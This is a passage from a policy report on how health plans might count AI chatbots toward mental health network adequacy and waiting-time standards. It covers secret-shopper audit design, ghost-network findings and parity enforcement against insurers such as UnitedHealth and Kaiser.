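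Some rules make it harder to count an AI service as part of a network. Medicare Advantage excludes telehealth-only providers from the minimum number of providers, which would exclude a chatbot too. The Marketplace survey covers only individual clinicians in listed specialties, such as psychologists and social workers, and identifies each by a National Provider Identifier, the number clinicians use for billing. Medicaid counts a telehealth appointment toward the waiting limit only if the provider also sees the plan's members in person.

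A clinic can get around both the Medicaid condition and the Marketplace survey. Medicaid's condition applies to the provider, so a clinic that offers a chatbot session today and a therapist in six weeks might pass because of the chatbot. The Marketplace survey uses whichever appointment is sooner, in person or by telehealth, and its definition of telehealth includes "remote evaluation of pre-recorded patient information". A therapist who skims the transcript of a chatbot's intake interview has arguably done that, though CMS presumably had in mind cases like a doctor looking at a photograph of a rash.

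Medicaid rules require states to consider telemedicine, e-visits and "other evolving and innovative technological solutions" when they set their travel and ratio standards. A plan could cite that phrase to argue that buying a chatbot justifies a lower ratio of therapists to members.

### The wait improves and the wait for a person doesn't

An AI service distorts waiting time more than any other measure, as a worked example shows. In one quarter, 1,000 members of the invented plan ask for mental health care. At first, all of them go to clinicians, and 300 wait 6 business days, 400 wait 14 and 300 wait 22.

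The plan then introduces a four-week AI-first requirement. It exempts 100 members, and the other 900 start with the chatbot on the day they ask for care. After four weeks (20 business days), 400 of the 900 ask for a clinician. Meanwhile, the plan has cut clinicians' appointments for new patients by more than half, so waits are longer even though fewer people are waiting. Of the 500 members who see a clinician, a fifth wait 8 days, half wait 20 and the rest wait 30, on top of any time spent with the chatbot.

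| | Before | After, if the chatbot counts as an appointment | After, from first request to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in the calculation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Median wait (business days) | 14 | 0 | 40 |
| Average wait (business days) | 14 | 2.1 | 36.6 |
| Share seen within 10 business days | 30% | 92% | 4% |

The plan used to fall far short of a 90% standard and now appears to meet it, but the median wait for a person has nearly tripled. Even if the plan counted the wait only from the end of the four weeks, the median would be 20 days, up from 14.

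The last column leaves out 500 members who never saw a clinician. Some got better with the chatbot, which is a benefit, and others gave up. Waiting times don't show how many did each, so a regulator also needs the number of members who started with software and never saw a clinician, along with their symptom scores.

The example uses members' waiting times, which a plan might publish or report to an employer. Surveys of clinicians are harder to distort, because adding one chatbot to a sample of 100 clinicians barely changes the result. The result would change sharply only if many clinics offered the chatbot as their first available appointment.

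### The telehealth credit

Regulators have already had to decide how to count providers with no local office. The American Hospital Association's *CMS issues final rule for Medicare Advantage, Part D plans* reports that in 2020 CMS gave Medicare Advantage plans a 10-percentage-point credit toward the travel standard for including telehealth providers. The credit covers twelve specialties, including psychiatry, and a draft of CMS's network guidance proposed adding clinical psychology and clinical social work.

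With the credit, a plan in an urban county passes if 80% of beneficiaries live near a psychiatrist instead of 90%, so twice as many can live too far away. In a rural county, the requirement falls from 85% to 75%. The plan earns the whole credit with "one or more" telehealth providers in the specialty, so a single remote psychiatrist with five available hours a week earns as much credit as a large video practice. Plans applying to enter a county get a separate 10-point credit during the review, and an urban applicant that received both would need only 70%.

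CMS (2020) said it wanted to encourage telehealth and take account of it in plans' networks. That is reasonable, since a patient who can see a psychiatrist by video doesn't need one within 60 miles for most purposes. A rule that ignored this would push plans to spend money on offices. Looser travel standards might also bring more plans to rural counties.

The American Medical Association opposes counting physicians who offer only telehealth toward network adequacy. It would let physicians who also see patients in person count on a limited basis, at the regulator's discretion, for example where a specialty is short of doctors. Many of its members have a financial interest in office visits, but its concern about patients is fair, because some people have no private room or reliable connection and others are too ill to treat remotely.

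Six years on, there is no good evidence on whether the credit reduced in-person access. CMS could find out from the provider lists that plans submit. It would identify the counties where plans passed only because of the credit, then check whether those plans later had fewer psychiatrists with local offices than similar plans that passed without it.

Until someone does this, the credit is a poor precedent for AI. A plan earns it by having a telehealth provider, whatever that provider's capacity, and can then have fewer members living near a clinician. If CMS added a similar credit for chatbots, every payer could claim it within a week, and a plan with both credits could have 30% of its urban beneficiaries living beyond the limit.

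### What reviews of networks have found

Adequacy filings may not catch this, because they have caught little before. HHS OIG, the inspector general whose review found ghost networks in Medicare Advantage, notes that regulators typically measure compliance using data on the providers that plans say are in their networks. A plan can therefore pass by listing clinicians whom no patient can get in to see.

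CMS generally reviews each Medicare Advantage network every three years. The program covers about 35 million people. KFF Health News filed a Freedom of Information Act request covering a decade, and the documents it obtained include letters to only five insurers, about seven plans that failed network requirements between 2016 and 2022. The letters may not capture every problem, since a plan can add providers during a review. But given how many phantom clinicians the inspector general has found, the most likely explanation for so few citations is that the reviews miss most failures.

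CMS is stricter with exceptions. A plan can request one if a county lacks the providers it needs and the plan has contracted with others farther away. MedPAC (2023), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, found that CMS approved 28% of the requests it received in 2021 and denied 58%, while the rest turned out not to need review. CMS often rejects claims of scarcity when it examines them, so regulators should also examine insurers' claims that a shortage of therapists justifies using chatbots.

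CMS's *2024 Plan Year Federally-Facilitated Exchange Issuer Compliance Review Summary Report* (2026) covers 21 Marketplace insurers in 14 states, chosen partly because they seemed risky. It found directory errors at every insurer, and its summary also mentions failures to meet travel standards "in certain categories". The results table doesn't count these failures, so nobody outside CMS can tell whether one insurer failed or most did.

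The standard is also easy to meet. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Enrollees Have Access to About Half of the Physicians* finds that plan networks include about half of the physicians available in traditional Medicare. MedPAC's *Provider networks and prior authorization in Medicare Advantage* (2024) notes that networks can filter out low-performing providers, so a narrow network isn't necessarily a bad one. A plan that already meets the standard with half the physicians has little need to count an AI service, so the plans most tempted to do so are those that would otherwise fail.

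### Wording that would close the gap

The Kennedy Forum (2026), in a model network standard for mental health care, calls benefits "effectively meaningless" if members can't find a provider to deliver them. For that to be enforceable against a plan with a chatbot, the rule has to define who can be a provider and when a wait ends. Something like this would work:

- A provider is an individual who holds a current state license to deliver the covered service and has an individual National Provider Identifier.
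- A provider counts only for the hours in which they are personally available to treat the plan's members.
- A wait begins when the member first asks for care. It ends when a provider begins a live conversation with the member, in person or remotely.
- Time with software doesn't stop the clock, even if a provider reviews the conversation later.
- The plan reports its use of AI services separately, including how many members asked for a provider and how long they waited.

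The clause about hours deals with nominal supervision, because under it a therapist who spends the year signing off chatbot sessions would add almost nothing to the network. California's rules on telephone triage are already close to the live-conversation clause, since they define triage as an assessment by a physician, nurse or other qualified health professional.

These clauses require a license but not an office. Medicaid's waiting rule does require an office, which keeps chatbots out but also excludes a human therapist who works only by video. For a county with no therapists, requiring only a license seems better, because talking therapy doesn't need a physical examination and a remote therapist is often the only human a rural plan could realistically offer. The American Medical Association would disagree, and it would be right about some psychiatric patients, so a rule could still require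 some in-person capacity for them.

### What a strict definition costs where there are no clinicians

A strict definition has drawbacks in such counties. If the invented plan has 1,000 members and no therapist in one of them, and 8% of those members want ten sessions a year, the plan needs 800 sessions. These would cost $88,000 at the usual $110 each, or $160,000 if remote therapists hold out for $200. The chatbot costs $12,000. An insurer could spread the $148,000 difference over all 100,000 members for about $1.50 each, but one that operates only in that region might leave, and if it was the county's only insurer, people could lose their coverage altogether. The remote therapists would also probably have less time for patients in cities.

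Existing rules already make allowances for places with few nearby providers, without counting software as part of the network. CMS can lengthen a county's Medicare Advantage travel limit to the distance within which 90% of people could reach a provider, rounded up to the next 5 miles. Plans can also ask for an exception. Under the Medicaid rule, for contract years starting on or after July 9, 2026, a state considering an exception must take into account what the plan pays the type of provider it says it can't find. For example, an insurer that reports a shortage while offering $70 a session would have to explain that rate.

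The chatbot should also be handled as an exception. The regulator could approve it as an interim service for members who are waiting, on the condition that the plan keeps offering remote therapists at the going rate and applies again each year. Members would get the software just as soon as if it counted toward the network, and the regulator's records would still show that the plan is short of clinicians.

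## Auditing access by posing as a patient

An auditor can check a plan's network filings by having secret shoppers try to book appointments. Because the clinics don't know about the test, the results come close to what a member would experience. Researchers, regulators and journalists have used this method to investigate ghost networks for years. With some changes, it can also show where a plan has replaced clinicians with software.

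### What callers found in five states

The Ohio State study appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* on October 16, 2026. Over the previous autumn and winter, callers tried 5,822 listings for psychiatrists and psychologists from the directory of the largest commercial insurer in each of five states (Virginia, New Jersey, Delaware, Rhode Island and Montana).

LaPointe's reported success rate of less than a quarter excludes every call without a clear outcome. Ohio State University's *Having insurance doesn't mean you can get a mental health appointment* reports that the researchers could analyze only 2,252 calls, because most of the others reached a machine. Of those 2,252, 24% led to an appointment with the listed clinician and 31% to one with any clinician at the practice. As shares of all calls, the figures are 9% and 12%, according to Psychiatric News' *Few Calls to Mental Health Clinicians Result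 in Appointment* (2026).

Directory errors affected 56% of the calls with a clear outcome, most often wrong contact details or the wrong specialty. The error rate ranged from 45% at Horizon in New Jersey to 71% at CareFirst in Virginia. In another 22% of calls, the directory led to the right place, but the clinician had no room. Callers who got a date faced an average wait of 23 days for a psychiatrist and 17 for a psychologist.

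Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Commercial health plans have many “ghost” mental health providers*, points out that callers tried each listing once and left no messages, so a patient who persisted would probably succeed more than 9% of the time. But callers also stopped checking a listing at the first error. If the phone number was wrong, they didn't find out whether the clinician was in the network, so the true error rate is probably higher than 56%. All five insurers belong to the Blue Cross Blue Shield group, and results may differ for smaller insurers. Inseparable, a mental health advocacy organization, paid for the study.

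### What the claims showed

Federal investigators have a method that doesn't depend on anyone answering the phone. For *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans Have Limited Behavioral Health* (2025), HHS OIG took the directories of 60 plans in ten counties and checked each listed psychiatrist, psychologist and clinical social worker against the plan's records of services. It counted a clinician as inactive if no member of the plan had received a service from them in 2023. By this measure, an average of 55% of listed clinicians were inactive in Medicare Advantage plans and 28% in Medicaid plans.

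Plans varied widely. At one Medicare Advantage plan, 353 of the 356 listed clinicians were inactive, compared with 24 of 272 at another plan. The averages exclude eight plans that listed no behavioral health clinicians in the county.

An inactive clinician might be available and never hear from a member, so the investigators surveyed a random sample of 331 inactive clinicians and got answers about 247. They estimated that 72% of inactive clinicians should not have been in the directory. Nearly half of the inactive clinicians didn't work at any address the plan gave, including one listed at 19 locations who had retired years before. If the 72% rate was the same in both programs, roughly 40% of Medicare Advantage listings and 20% of Medicaid listings were wrong.

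Many listed clinicians exist but have no room for new patients. In HHS OIG's *Availability of Surveyed Behavioral Health Providers to Treat New Patients*, 45% of active behavioral health providers said they couldn't take new Medicare or Medicaid patients, and about a quarter of the rest had waits of more than 30 days. That left about four in ten who could see a new patient within a month.

Checking claims costs little and covers every clinician in a directory, but a plan using AI could easily distort the results. If the plan recorded chatbot sessions under a supervising therapist's billing number, that therapist would look very active even without ever speaking to a member.

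### Earlier audits, and why their rates differ

The New York attorney general's office published an audit of 13 health plans in 2023. Its callers phoned clinicians whom the plans listed as accepting new patients, and AGG's *Mental Health Crisis* reports that they got an appointment with 14% of them. The rate ranged from zero to 35% across the plans.

Staff of the US Senate Finance Committee tried 120 listings from 12 Medicare Advantage plans for a May 3, 2023 hearing on ghost networks. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Haunted Health* gives their success rate as 18%, and mentions a rate of 8% in a *Seattle Times* test of Washington State's largest insurers. Arizona's insurance department had a much higher success rate when it called clinicians in five insurers' individual-market plans. According to ProPublica, 37% of those calls failed, so 63% succeeded.

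| Audit | Listings | Share with an appointment | Base for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State, five states | 5,822 | 24% or 9% | Calls with a clear outcome, or all calls |
| Affordable Care Act plans, 2025 study | 2,152 | 15% | Listings that callers could fully verify |
| New York attorney general | 396 | 14% | Everyone contacted |
| Senate Finance Committee | 120 | 18% | All listings |
| *Seattle Times* | 400 | 8% | All listings |
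| Arizona insurance department | 580 | 63% | All calls |

*ACA Network Regulatory Filings Are Inaccurate, Poorly Match Provider Directories* (2025) also found an average wait of 33 days.

Differences between insurers explain some of the spread, but a good deal of it comes from method, and the choice of denominator matters most. *Best Practices for Medicaid Secret Shopper Survey Implementation* (Machledt and Yiu, 2025), a guide from the National Health Law Program, shows this with a survey of dentists in Iowa's Medicaid plans. Callers tried 334 dentists, reached 287 and got appointments with 62. Iowa divided appointments by dentists reached and reported 21.6%. Illinois also counts clinicians who don't respond, which would have given Iowa 18.5%. Oregon leaves out most of the clinicians it samples, and its method would have given Iowa 55%. In Oregon's own survey, callers tried 2,573 providers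 and the state calculated compliance from 251.

The source of the sample also affects an audit's results. An audit can draw on the public directory, as a patient would, or on the list that the plan files with its regulator, and the two can differ greatly. HHS OIG's *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Network Lists May Compromise State Oversight of Access*, which covers maternity care, found that almost half of the providers on the lists that plans sent to states were missing from the plans' online directories. About a quarter said they weren't in the network at all. When the same investigators checked the online directories, they found that 9% of providers were out of network. TechTarget reports that the share was 22% at Centene, 6% at UnitedHealthcare and 4% at Elevance. An audit can also sample clinicians near one invented patient, but its results then depend on where the researchers placed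 the patient.

Some offices won't discuss appointment dates until they have checked the caller's insurance, so a caller without a valid member number may record a failure where a real member would have succeeded. Machledt and Yiu suggest that states issue provisional Medicaid numbers for these calls, and that callers pose as a relative, who can more plausibly lack the details. The caller's language also affects results. In a Connecticut survey, Spanish-speaking callers got appointments 16.7% of the time, against 26% for the whole sample, and more than a third of them were told that the clinic had no provision for Spanish speakers.

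The Senate staff called about ten listings per plan. If 18% of a plan's clinicians were available, ten calls would still find none about one time in seven. The audit therefore provides some evidence about Medicare Advantage as a whole but almost none about any single plan.

### What followed, and whether directories improved

Insurers are already required to keep their provider directories accurate. Since 2022, the federal No Surprises Act has required commercial plans to verify their listings every 90 days and to charge in-network prices to members who relied on a wrong one. Medicare and Medicaid plans generally have to update their lists quarterly or within 30 days of learning about a change. California was among the first states to pass a directory accuracy law, which covers both Medicaid and commercial plans. *Provider Directory Inaccuracy and Timely Access for Mental Health Care* examines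 mental health listings in California and places its results among studies suggesting that such laws have not protected consumers much.

Audits have mostly led to more audits, though Rivkin Radler's *OIG Report Exposes “Ghost Networks” Across U.S* records a later penalty by New York's attorney general against one insurer, MVP Health Care. ProPublica reports that regulators have known about ghost networks for years and have resisted penalizing insurers. In October 2025, HHS OIG recommended that CMS use service records to find inactive clinicians, work with states on Medicaid directories and continue exploring a national directory. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, saying it was already doing much of this, and OIG still lists all three as unimplemented.

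There is little sign that directories have improved. *Ghost Networks* (Young, 2026) cites a 2018 CMS review that found errors in 48% of Medicare Advantage location listings, and in as many as 98% for some plans. The Ohio State figure eight years later is 56%. The two studies measured different things in different kinds of plan, so they can't show that directories got worse. Few regulators repeat an audit in a way that would reveal a trend. Kentucky, for example, has surveyed its Medicaid plans regularly since 2019 but changes the specialty each year.

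Insurers have a partial defense for inaccurate directories, because physicians' practices have to send updates to an average of 20 payers, each with its own forms. In interviews for *Medicaid managed care organizations' experiences with network adequacy*, 27 executives at 19 Medicaid plans described logistical barriers to accuracy and regulations that often missed the real gaps in access. Simon Haeder, who led the Ohio State study, would prefer one central directory that clinicians maintain themselves. CMS has begun piloting a statewide version in Oklahoma. A shared directory would remove much of the insurers' defense, but it wouldn't make more appointments available.

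An AI service would easily meet the current accuracy rules because it doesn't move, retire or change its phone number, and it always accepts new patients. If a plan replaced its ghost listings with a chatbot, its directory would become more accurate but list fewer people. An audit for substitution therefore has to record who or what the caller reaches.

### Drawing the sample and writing the script

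An ordinary audit starts from a list of clinicians. Auditors still need that list, but they also need a sample of requests made through the plan's booking line, website or app, because substitution mostly happens there, before the patient reaches a clinician. These requests should cover every route the plan offers, at different times of day and from different parts of its territory. For the calls to clinicians, auditors should draw listings at random from the public directory and count every listing in the results, whether or not anyone answers.

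The script needs an invented patient with a fixed history, such as a 34-year-old with moderate depression, no current therapist and no thoughts of suicide, who opens with "I'd like to see a therapist, a person, once a week." Callers answer the usual screening questions from a prepared sheet, so that two callers don't get different results because one sounded sadder.

Two versions of the call are worth running. In one, the caller accepts whatever the plan offers first. In the other, the caller declines software and asks for a person up to three times. If 70% of the insistent callers get a clinician but only 20% of the agreeable ones do, the plan is in practice close to requiring members to try AI first, even though its written rules don't. Most members probably behave more like the agreeable caller, particularly when they are depressed.

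Machledt and Yiu pass on advice from researchers who design these surveys, such as piloting the script to find unexpected questions and using standard replies that end the call before a real booking. Callers should also vary their phone numbers and space repeat calls to the same clinic at least two weeks apart. Such precautions matter more when software answers, because a vendor that stores every conversation could search for similar calls that a receptionist might not notice. Names, wording and timing therefore need to vary as well.

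Test accounts are better than real members' accounts, because a member who enters scripted answers under their own name leaves a false depression score in their medical record. Giving false insurance details can be illegal, so callers without a regulator's backing shouldn't make up a member number.

### What to record

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Date, time and route of the request | The wait starts here, even if the plan starts its own clock later |
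| Who or what answered, and how the caller could tell | Software may not identify itself |
| Every transfer, in order | Shows whether the caller went in a circle |
| Each request for a person, and the reply | Separates a plan that lacks clinicians from one that withholds them |
| Name and license number of any clinician offered | The auditor can check both in the state's license register |
| First date offered with that clinician | The wait ends here, not at the first chat |
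| Anything said about cost or coverage | Reveals a free chatbot beside a $30 visit, or an unwritten AI-first requirement |

Some states forbid recording a call without everyone's consent, so callers there should take notes on a form.

An audit call answered by software can still be a success. If an automated assistant answered for a therapist who works alone and booked a real appointment, that would count as a success, and probably an improvement.

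Callers can log the date a clinician offers, but they shouldn't take up appointments that patients need. To learn when members actually saw someone, the auditor should sample members who asked for care in the same months and trace them in the claims. If callers are offered appointments within 9 days but members wait 40, the plan should explain the difference.

An audit's result can change greatly depending on how it counts chatbot sessions and unanswered requests. In a hypothetical audit of 290 requests, 73 lead to an offer of an appointment with a clinician within 10 business days, 37 lead to a later offer, 130 end with the chatbot, and 50 go unanswered. The success rate is 73 out of 290, or 25%. If the plan counts chatbot sessions as appointments and drops the unanswered requests, it can report 203 out of 240, or 85%, from the same log.

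### How many calls

The number of calls depends on the expected success rate, *p*, and the margin of error the auditor will accept, *e*:

calls = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

A success rate of 25% and a margin of five points require 3.84 × 0.1875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 290 calls. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person about two weeks. The margin applies to the whole sample, so an auditor who wants a separate figure for each of four plans needs about 290 calls per plan.

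The auditor needs more calls to find out what happens once somebody answers. If only 39% of calls have a clear outcome, as in the Ohio State study, it takes about 750 calls to get 290 usable ones. If several listed clinicians share a receptionist, calling all of them mostly measures the receptionist. With four clinicians per office and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the auditor would need two and a half times as many calls, so it is more efficient to call one clinician per office. A small network requires fewer calls. The invented plan has 50 therapists, so the auditor should call all of them. The size of the network doesn't limit the number of requests the auditor can make to the plan's own booking line.

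Comparisons need more calls. With 290 calls before a chatbot arrives and 290 afterwards, an audit has a better than 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 25% to 15%. Detecting a fall from 25% to 20% would take about 1,090 calls each time. The same sample sizes apply to a parity audit, in which callers also ask for a physical therapist, using a matching script. If the plan sends people with bad knees to a person and people with depression to an app, the two call logs are evidence of how the plan operates, which members who sue usually struggle to find.

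An audit can miss rare failures. If none of 290 requests turns up a chatbot posing as a therapist, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would be 80 people a year in a plan where 8,000 seek therapy.

### The high-risk script

Some callers should describe an emergency, because the worst outcome of automated triage is that a suicidal patient gets an app or a routine appointment. These calls are also the part of the audit that could do harm, since a caller who reports suicidal thoughts may occupy a crisis clinician someone else needs or lead a clinic to send the police to an address.

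An ethics board should approve the script first, and a licensed clinician should be on hand for every call. Callers should never contact emergency numbers or crisis lines, or give a real address. As soon as a qualified person takes over, the caller should reveal the test and end it, since the auditor has the answer by then. If the system sends a high-risk caller to an app, the auditor should tell the plan the same day, because real patients are using that system.

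These limits keep the number of live calls small, and thirty calls without a mistake would be compatible with a system that fails almost one time in ten. The auditor can run most of the tests through test accounts on a copy of the system that doesn't alert staff. Several hundred runs there take up no clinical time. They can include harder cases, such as a patient who denies present thoughts of suicide but mentions an attempt last month, which Kaiser's telephone script reportedly missed. The auditor can then use the few live calls to check whether the real system behaves like the copy and whether a person responds to its alerts.

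### Failures that older audits didn't look for

Ghost-network audits look for wrong numbers, closed practices and clinicians who have left. AI substitution can produce some different failures.

To find out whether an AI is being presented as a clinician, the caller should ask "Am I talking to a person?" and then "What is your license number?" A chatbot that claims to be human immediately fails the test. A more common problem may be a message signed by a named therapist who never read the conversation. The caller can ask the therapist's office whether the therapist read it, and a regulator can check the answer against the access logs.

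A caller can get stuck in a referral loop, where the chatbot tells them to find a therapist in the directory, the directory sends them to the booking page, and the booking page recommends the chatbot. Each step looks like help and none is a refusal, so an auditor needs a stopping rule to count these loops, such as three returns to software, or 10 business days after the request with no appointment date from a clinician. Callers who reach the limit should count as failures and stay in the average wait, with a wait at least as long as the time they spent trying.

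A listed human clinician may answer the phone and be in the network but never have an opening. One call can't distinguish this clinician from a therapist having a busy month, and neither can a few. A therapist who has an opening one week in four would turn away all four callers on separate occasions about 32% of the time. Claims are more useful here, if the auditor counts new patients. The inspector general's test would treat a therapist as active for seeing one long-standing patient, but one who has seen no new plan member for a year adds nothing for people now looking for a therapist.

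### Who can run an audit

Newspapers, unions and universities can all call clinics, and journalists and researchers have done much of this work, but they can't get test accounts or claims from the plan. A self-funded employer can require both in its contract with the administrator, and no one else routinely audits its network this way. State insurance departments, attorneys general and the Labor Department can demand the records behind the calls.

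On the federal Marketplace, insurers hire the surveyors, but CMS supplies the pool of clinicians to survey and can ask for the paperwork. Forvis Mazars' *FFE Appointment Wait Time Standards* (2026) notes that the survey runs from January 1 to May 31 each year, so an insurer knows when to put extra staff on the phones. Calls spread across the year would be a better test.

Medicaid's rules are stricter. Once they take effect in 2029, each state must hire a surveyor that isn't part of its Medicaid agency and has no ownership ties to the plans. Every year, the surveyor must call a random sample of clinicians from across the plan's whole territory. According to eCFR, it must check each clinician's network status, address and phone number, and whether they are taking new members. It has three business days to tell the state about an error, and the state has three more to tell the plan, which then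 has 30 days to correct its directory. States must post the results online. If access falls short, eCFR provides for a "remedy plan" to improve it.

The required checks don't cover whether a person or software answered, and the rule doesn't specify whether unanswered listings count in the calculation. Machledt and Yiu want CMS to count every provider called. Plans will reasonably object that a missed call doesn't prove a listing is a ghost, but repeat calls can largely address this.

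States can act before the deadline and without better federal wording. In 2022, 28 states used secret shoppers to monitor Medicaid plans, and the federal government will pay up to 75% of the cost. A state that adds the question "who or what answered?" to its secret-shopper form this year would have several years of figures on AI substitution before the national surveys begin.

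## What enforcement has cost payers, and what would deter them

An auditor's findings cost a payer nothing until a regulator, a court or a customer acts on them. Under the federal parity law, a plan that regulators catch can usually end the matter by dropping the rule they object to. It gives up future savings but keeps the money the rule has already saved, so it risks little by trying such a rule. Heavier sanctions exist, but regulators have rarely used them.

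### From dollar limits to document requests

The Mental Health Parity Act of 1996 stopped large employers' plans from setting lower annual or lifetime dollar limits for mental health care than for medical care. Plans could still charge higher copayments for therapy or cover fewer visits until the 2008 parity law banned that too.

For the next twelve years, federal enforcement relied mainly on persuasion. The Department of Labor sought "voluntary global corrections", in which an insurer or administrator fixes a problem in every plan it runs. Its staff also took up individual complaints. The department's *FY 2017 MHPAEA Enforcement* describes a worker whose plan had refused to pay for a son's intensive outpatient therapy and had called its medical criteria proprietary. After a federal adviser stepped in, the plan paid $48,000, which was only the cost of the therapy.

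The duty to write comparative analyses, which began in February 2021, gave regulators a document they could demand. EBSA, the Labor Department's benefits agency, quickly began requesting them. JD Supra's *DOL Signals Heightened Enforcement of Non-Quantitative Treatment Limitation Requirements* reports 156 request letters by the end of October 2021, and Vorys' *2022 MHPAEA Report to Congress* reports 80 letters telling plans that their answers were insufficient.

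The table covers both federal agencies from then until July 2025. The figures come from the Department of Labor (2023) and the *2024 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2025) by the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury. Those for the report issued in early 2026 come from McDermott Will & Schulte's *Mental health parity compliance continues to challenge employer health plans* (2026).

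| Period | Agency | Requests | Insufficiency letters | Initial findings of violation | Final findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 to mid-2022 | EBSA | 182 | 138 | 53 | 3 |
| | CMS | 26 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Mid-2022 to July 2023 | EBSA | 17 | 45 | 13 | None listed |
| | CMS | 22 | 10 | 19 | 3 |
| August 2023 to July 2025 | EBSA | 42 | 14 | 25 | 5 |
| | CMS | 43 | 62 | 9 | 10 |

EBSA's requests fell from about ten a month in the first period to fewer than two in the last. According to Mercer's *Trump administration puts its stamp on mental health parity* (2026), EBSA attributed the drop in its insufficiency letters partly to better analyses from some plans, but CMS saw no marked improvement in the same years. CMS issued twice as many final findings as EBSA, although EBSA oversees more than two million plans and CMS oversees about 91,000 state and local government plans and the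 insurers in a few states. Together they issued 26 final findings in four and a half years.

The number of letters is a poor measure of how many people enforcement reaches, because one administrator can change thousands of plans at once. BenefitsLink's *2025 MHPAEA Report to Congress* (2026) quotes EBSA's claim that its work in the last period led to corrections in more than 39,000 plans covering over 18 million people. An earlier correction involved a rule similar to an AI-first requirement, in which one plan made members go through its employee assistance program before they could use their mental health benefits. When the plan dropped the rule, more than 4,000 people could go to a clinician directly. The Labor Department's account mentions no penalty.

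State regulators also review insurers' documents and can usually fine them. In 2025, New Mexico raised 537 possible compliance problems with insurers, according to Mondaq, and insurers reprocessed or corrected more than 100 claims. Crowell & Moring expects state enforcement to keep growing while the federal government softens its tone.

### What the Labor Department cannot do

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *EBSA Faced Challenges Enforcing Compliance with Mental Health Parity Laws and Requirements* (2025) explains why the letters rarely lead to further action. EBSA cannot fine anyone for violating the parity law, and ERISA bars it from enforcing that law against insurers. It can sue an insurer that acts as a fiduciary, but only for breaching its fiduciary duty. A plan that receives a final finding must notify its members, and its name appears in the report to Congress.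 The review then ends, even if the plan has corrected nothing.

Plans have little reason to hurry. EBSA sent insufficiency letters about 418 limits on care and got no reply about 267 of them. Its officials suspected that some plans answered slowly on purpose, knowing they would have several chances to fix their analyses. When EBSA did decide whether to issue a final finding, the decision took 13 months on average, and one finding took almost three years. The number of EBSA investigators fell from 404 to 326 between 2018 and 2024, and the temporary funding that paid for 117 of them has since run out.

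One investigation shows how hard it is for EBSA to act when the company responsible is a contractor. In January 2020, EBSA found that the company processing one self-funded plan's claims automatically denied drug tests for patients with an addiction diagnosis. The company fixed the problem for that plan but refused to do so for the 30 others it served, which covered more than 170,000 people. EBSA couldn't cite the company, so it asked all 30 plans for their analyses and urged them to press the company to change. Most of them hadn't known about the denials. The case took more than 20 investigators over 2,100 hours and 33 months. EBSA could face the same process if an administrator used one chatbot for 30 employers' plans.

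The federal government does have one very large penalty, an excise tax of $100 a day that the Treasury can charge an employer for each person affected by a parity violation. EBSA has never referred a plan for it. Its officials told the inspector general that the tax falls on the employer, who may not have caused the violation, and that a huge bill might lead the employer to drop mental health benefits, which federal law allows. EBSA had also referred no case over these limits for litigation since 2021.

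### United's therapy algorithm

UnitedHealth used an algorithm called ALERT to limit therapy. The company had built it years earlier to identify patients at risk of suicide, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by DCReport (2024). After the parity law, United could no longer control costs through higher copayments or stricter visit limits, but it could still decide what care was medically necessary. ALERT made that easier by finding the outliers.

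*UnitedHealth mental health policies put patient care at risk* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that United settled with New York's attorney general for $14.3 million in 2021 and agreed to stop using ALERT. The agreement covered only plans in New York and plans under federal jurisdiction. InsuranceNewsNet, which also carried the investigation, reports that United's subsidiary Optum kept flagging patients who had more than 30 sessions in eight months.

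Regulators had banned one program in certain places, and the company continued the practice. A ban on one chatbot would have the same weakness, since a payer could switch vendors.

### Twelve years of Wit v. United Behavioral Health

Patients sued United Behavioral Health, United's mental health administrator, in 2014 over its guidelines for deciding who needed treatment. In 2019, the federal judge Joseph Spero found them stricter than accepted clinical standards. The remedy he ordered in 2020 would have been expensive. The Kennedy Forum reports that United would have had to reprocess about 67,000 claims for 50,000 patients, half of them children, and Mondaq reports that a court-appointed monitor would have overseen the company for ten years.

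An appeals court ended that. It held that the plans did not require United's guidelines to fully match accepted standards, and it threw out the patients' claim for denied benefits. Their claim that United had written the guidelines to serve its own finances survived, as Wille (2025) explains in *United Behavioral Health Patients’ Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Amended Remedies Order* (2026) on February 3. The order declares that United's misconduct was "willful and systematic". It permanently bans the old guidelines and requires United to use accurate ones for five years wherever a plan's terms call for care that meets accepted standards. It awards the patients no money and doesn't reopen their claims.

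The court's reasoning is useful for judging AI services. It found that a less intensive level of care is appropriate only if it is likely to be safe and "just as effective". A payer should have to pass a similar comparison with clinicians before replacing them. The court also found that choosing a level of care requires assessing many kinds of information about the patient. An administrator that wrote an AI-first requirement into its clinical guidelines to save money could face a similar claim, and its internal business case would be the main evidence. An employer that wrote the same rule into the plan itself probably could not face such a claim, because ERISA treats plan design as a business decision.

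### Kaiser's two settlements

Kaiser Permanente settled with California's Department of Managed Health Care in October 2023, paying a $50 million fine and agreeing to spend $150 million over five years to improve mental health care. The federal settlement followed in February 2026. Its full text is public, so it provides more information about software.

Under the Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release*, Kaiser must pay at least $28,323,219 to members who couldn't get timely or suitable care in its network between January 2021 and September 2024 and paid for it elsewhere. The department couldn't fine Kaiser for a parity violation, so it used an ERISA provision that sets a penalty of 20% of the amount it recovers for a breach of fiduciary duty. The penalty came to $5.66 million, but the department accepted half, or $2.83 million. Kaiser acknowledged that it had at times failed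 to oversee the medical groups that treat its members, but not that it had violated the parity law.

For two years, Kaiser must also send the department quarterly reports on problems with access and annual reports comparing its mental health network with its medical one. The data include waiting times, travel distances, complaints, and the ratio of clinicians to members. The benchmark is for 80% of first mental health appointments to take place within 10 business days.

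The part most relevant to AI is about the behavioral health index, a score that Kaiser calculated from patients' answers about their well-being, depression, anxiety and daily functioning. Kaiser acknowledged that clinicians may have been able to rely on the score to decide how much care a patient needed. Kaiser can no longer let clinicians in its network use it "as the sole determinant" of the level or length of care. The treating clinician must make those decisions according to accepted standards.

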